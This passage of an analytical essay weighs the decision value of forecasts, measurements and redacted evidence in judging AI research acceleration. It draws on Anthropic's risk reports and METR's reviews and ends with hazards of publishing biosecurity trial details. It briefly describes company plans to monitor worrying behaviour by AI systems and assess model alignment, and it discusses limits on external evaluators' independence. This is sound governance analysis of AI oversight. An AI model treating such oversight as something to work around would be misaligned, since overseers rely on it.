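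Acting on expectation can make sense in that position. Suppose precautions cost $10 million a month and prevent $30 million a month of expected harm once progress has doubled. There is an even chance that it has already doubled; otherwise, it will double in three months. Starting now wastes $30 million if progress has not yet doubled, or $15 million on average. Waiting three months loses a net $60 million if it has, or $30 million on average. Starting now is therefore better, and a perfect measurement delivered today would be worth the $15 million average waste it would avoid. A measurement that took eleven weeks would be worth only about $2 million, because it could avoid at most two weeks of unnecessary precautions. If the possible wait for the doubling were a year instead of three months, an immediate measurement would be worth $60 million.

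When progress is fast, good forecasts become more valuable, while knowing exactly where things stand matters less. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecasts. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share, and Zinner notes that the filing does not specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when it expects it.

It is also unclear how much METR's work contributed to the decision. Anthropic saw the assessment before publication because it had the right to redact it, but it attributes its determination to its own expectations. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations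 leaned towards thinking they had not. By November, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had crossed it, according to a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that the assessment led many people to expect faster progress, though his own views changed little because he already expected it. The public record doesn't show which choices followed from these changes of belief.

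The consequences of meeting the threshold are also partly unsettled. Anthropic's policy includes plans to record critical AI development work, look for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems inside the company, and assess its models' alignment systematically. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

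In May 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and that the staff survey it cited provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. This criticism had no visible effect on the company's rating. In August, Anthropic again rated that risk as low, although rud.is found the company less confident than before.

### Conclusions without the evidence

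METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it did this because the confidential material could help its competitors move faster.

A conclusion without its evidence can still be useful. In the four-parameter example, the developer has only two options, so it only needs to know whether expected harm exceeds $150 million. A truthful yes or no from someone who knew the exact number of attempts would be worth $45.4 million a year, as much as the number itself. The same answer would be worth $53.1 million to a second decision-maker, for whom restriction costs $100 million, compared with $54.7 million for the number.

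A yes-or-no answer is worth much less to people whose thresholds are far from $150 million. If restriction costs $1 billion, a decision-maker who hears yes learns only that expected harm is above $150 million, and on average it would be $445 million. They would release the system anyway, so the answer is worth nothing to them, while the number itself would be worth $10.5 million. A government considering a much more drastic step than Anthropic's own precautions may be in this position, which gives some support to Mowshowitz's suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report.

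A yes-or-no answer also hides how close the estimate was to the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. A reader of the public version could reasonably have imagined 1.3 and seen little reason to ask for another measurement, even though that was when another measurement was most valuable.

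The reader also has to trust the source. METR took no payment for the assessment, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR had less independence when it evaluated Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that outsiders could not see.

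Governments hold secret information about other parameters. An intelligence agency might be able to resolve a third of the log-variance in attempts, which would be worth about $20 million a year in the four-parameter example, more than the uplift trial is worth. If the agency can't tell the developer what it knows, that knowledge is worth nothing for the release decision. A yes or no answer would be valuable in this case because it could guide the developer without revealing how the agency found out.

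Some results are dangerous to publish. A trial that showed exactly which laboratory step stops most novices would help attackers as well as defenders. This danger can be counted as part of the study's cost. If publishing such a result raised the yearly chance of a $1 trillion outbreak by 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would be $10 million a year, five times what Active Site's trial cost. That is a tenth of what a repeat trial is worth to a decision-maker with a 0.5% threshold and a 5% expectation of fivefold uplift, but it would far exceed the trial's value to most others.

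The experts at the federation's roundtable suggested publishing the findings and sharing sensitive details with selected people through protected channels. This would suit the dangerous details of a biology trial. It would also let a regulator apply its own threshold to Anthropic's numbers without passing them to competitors.
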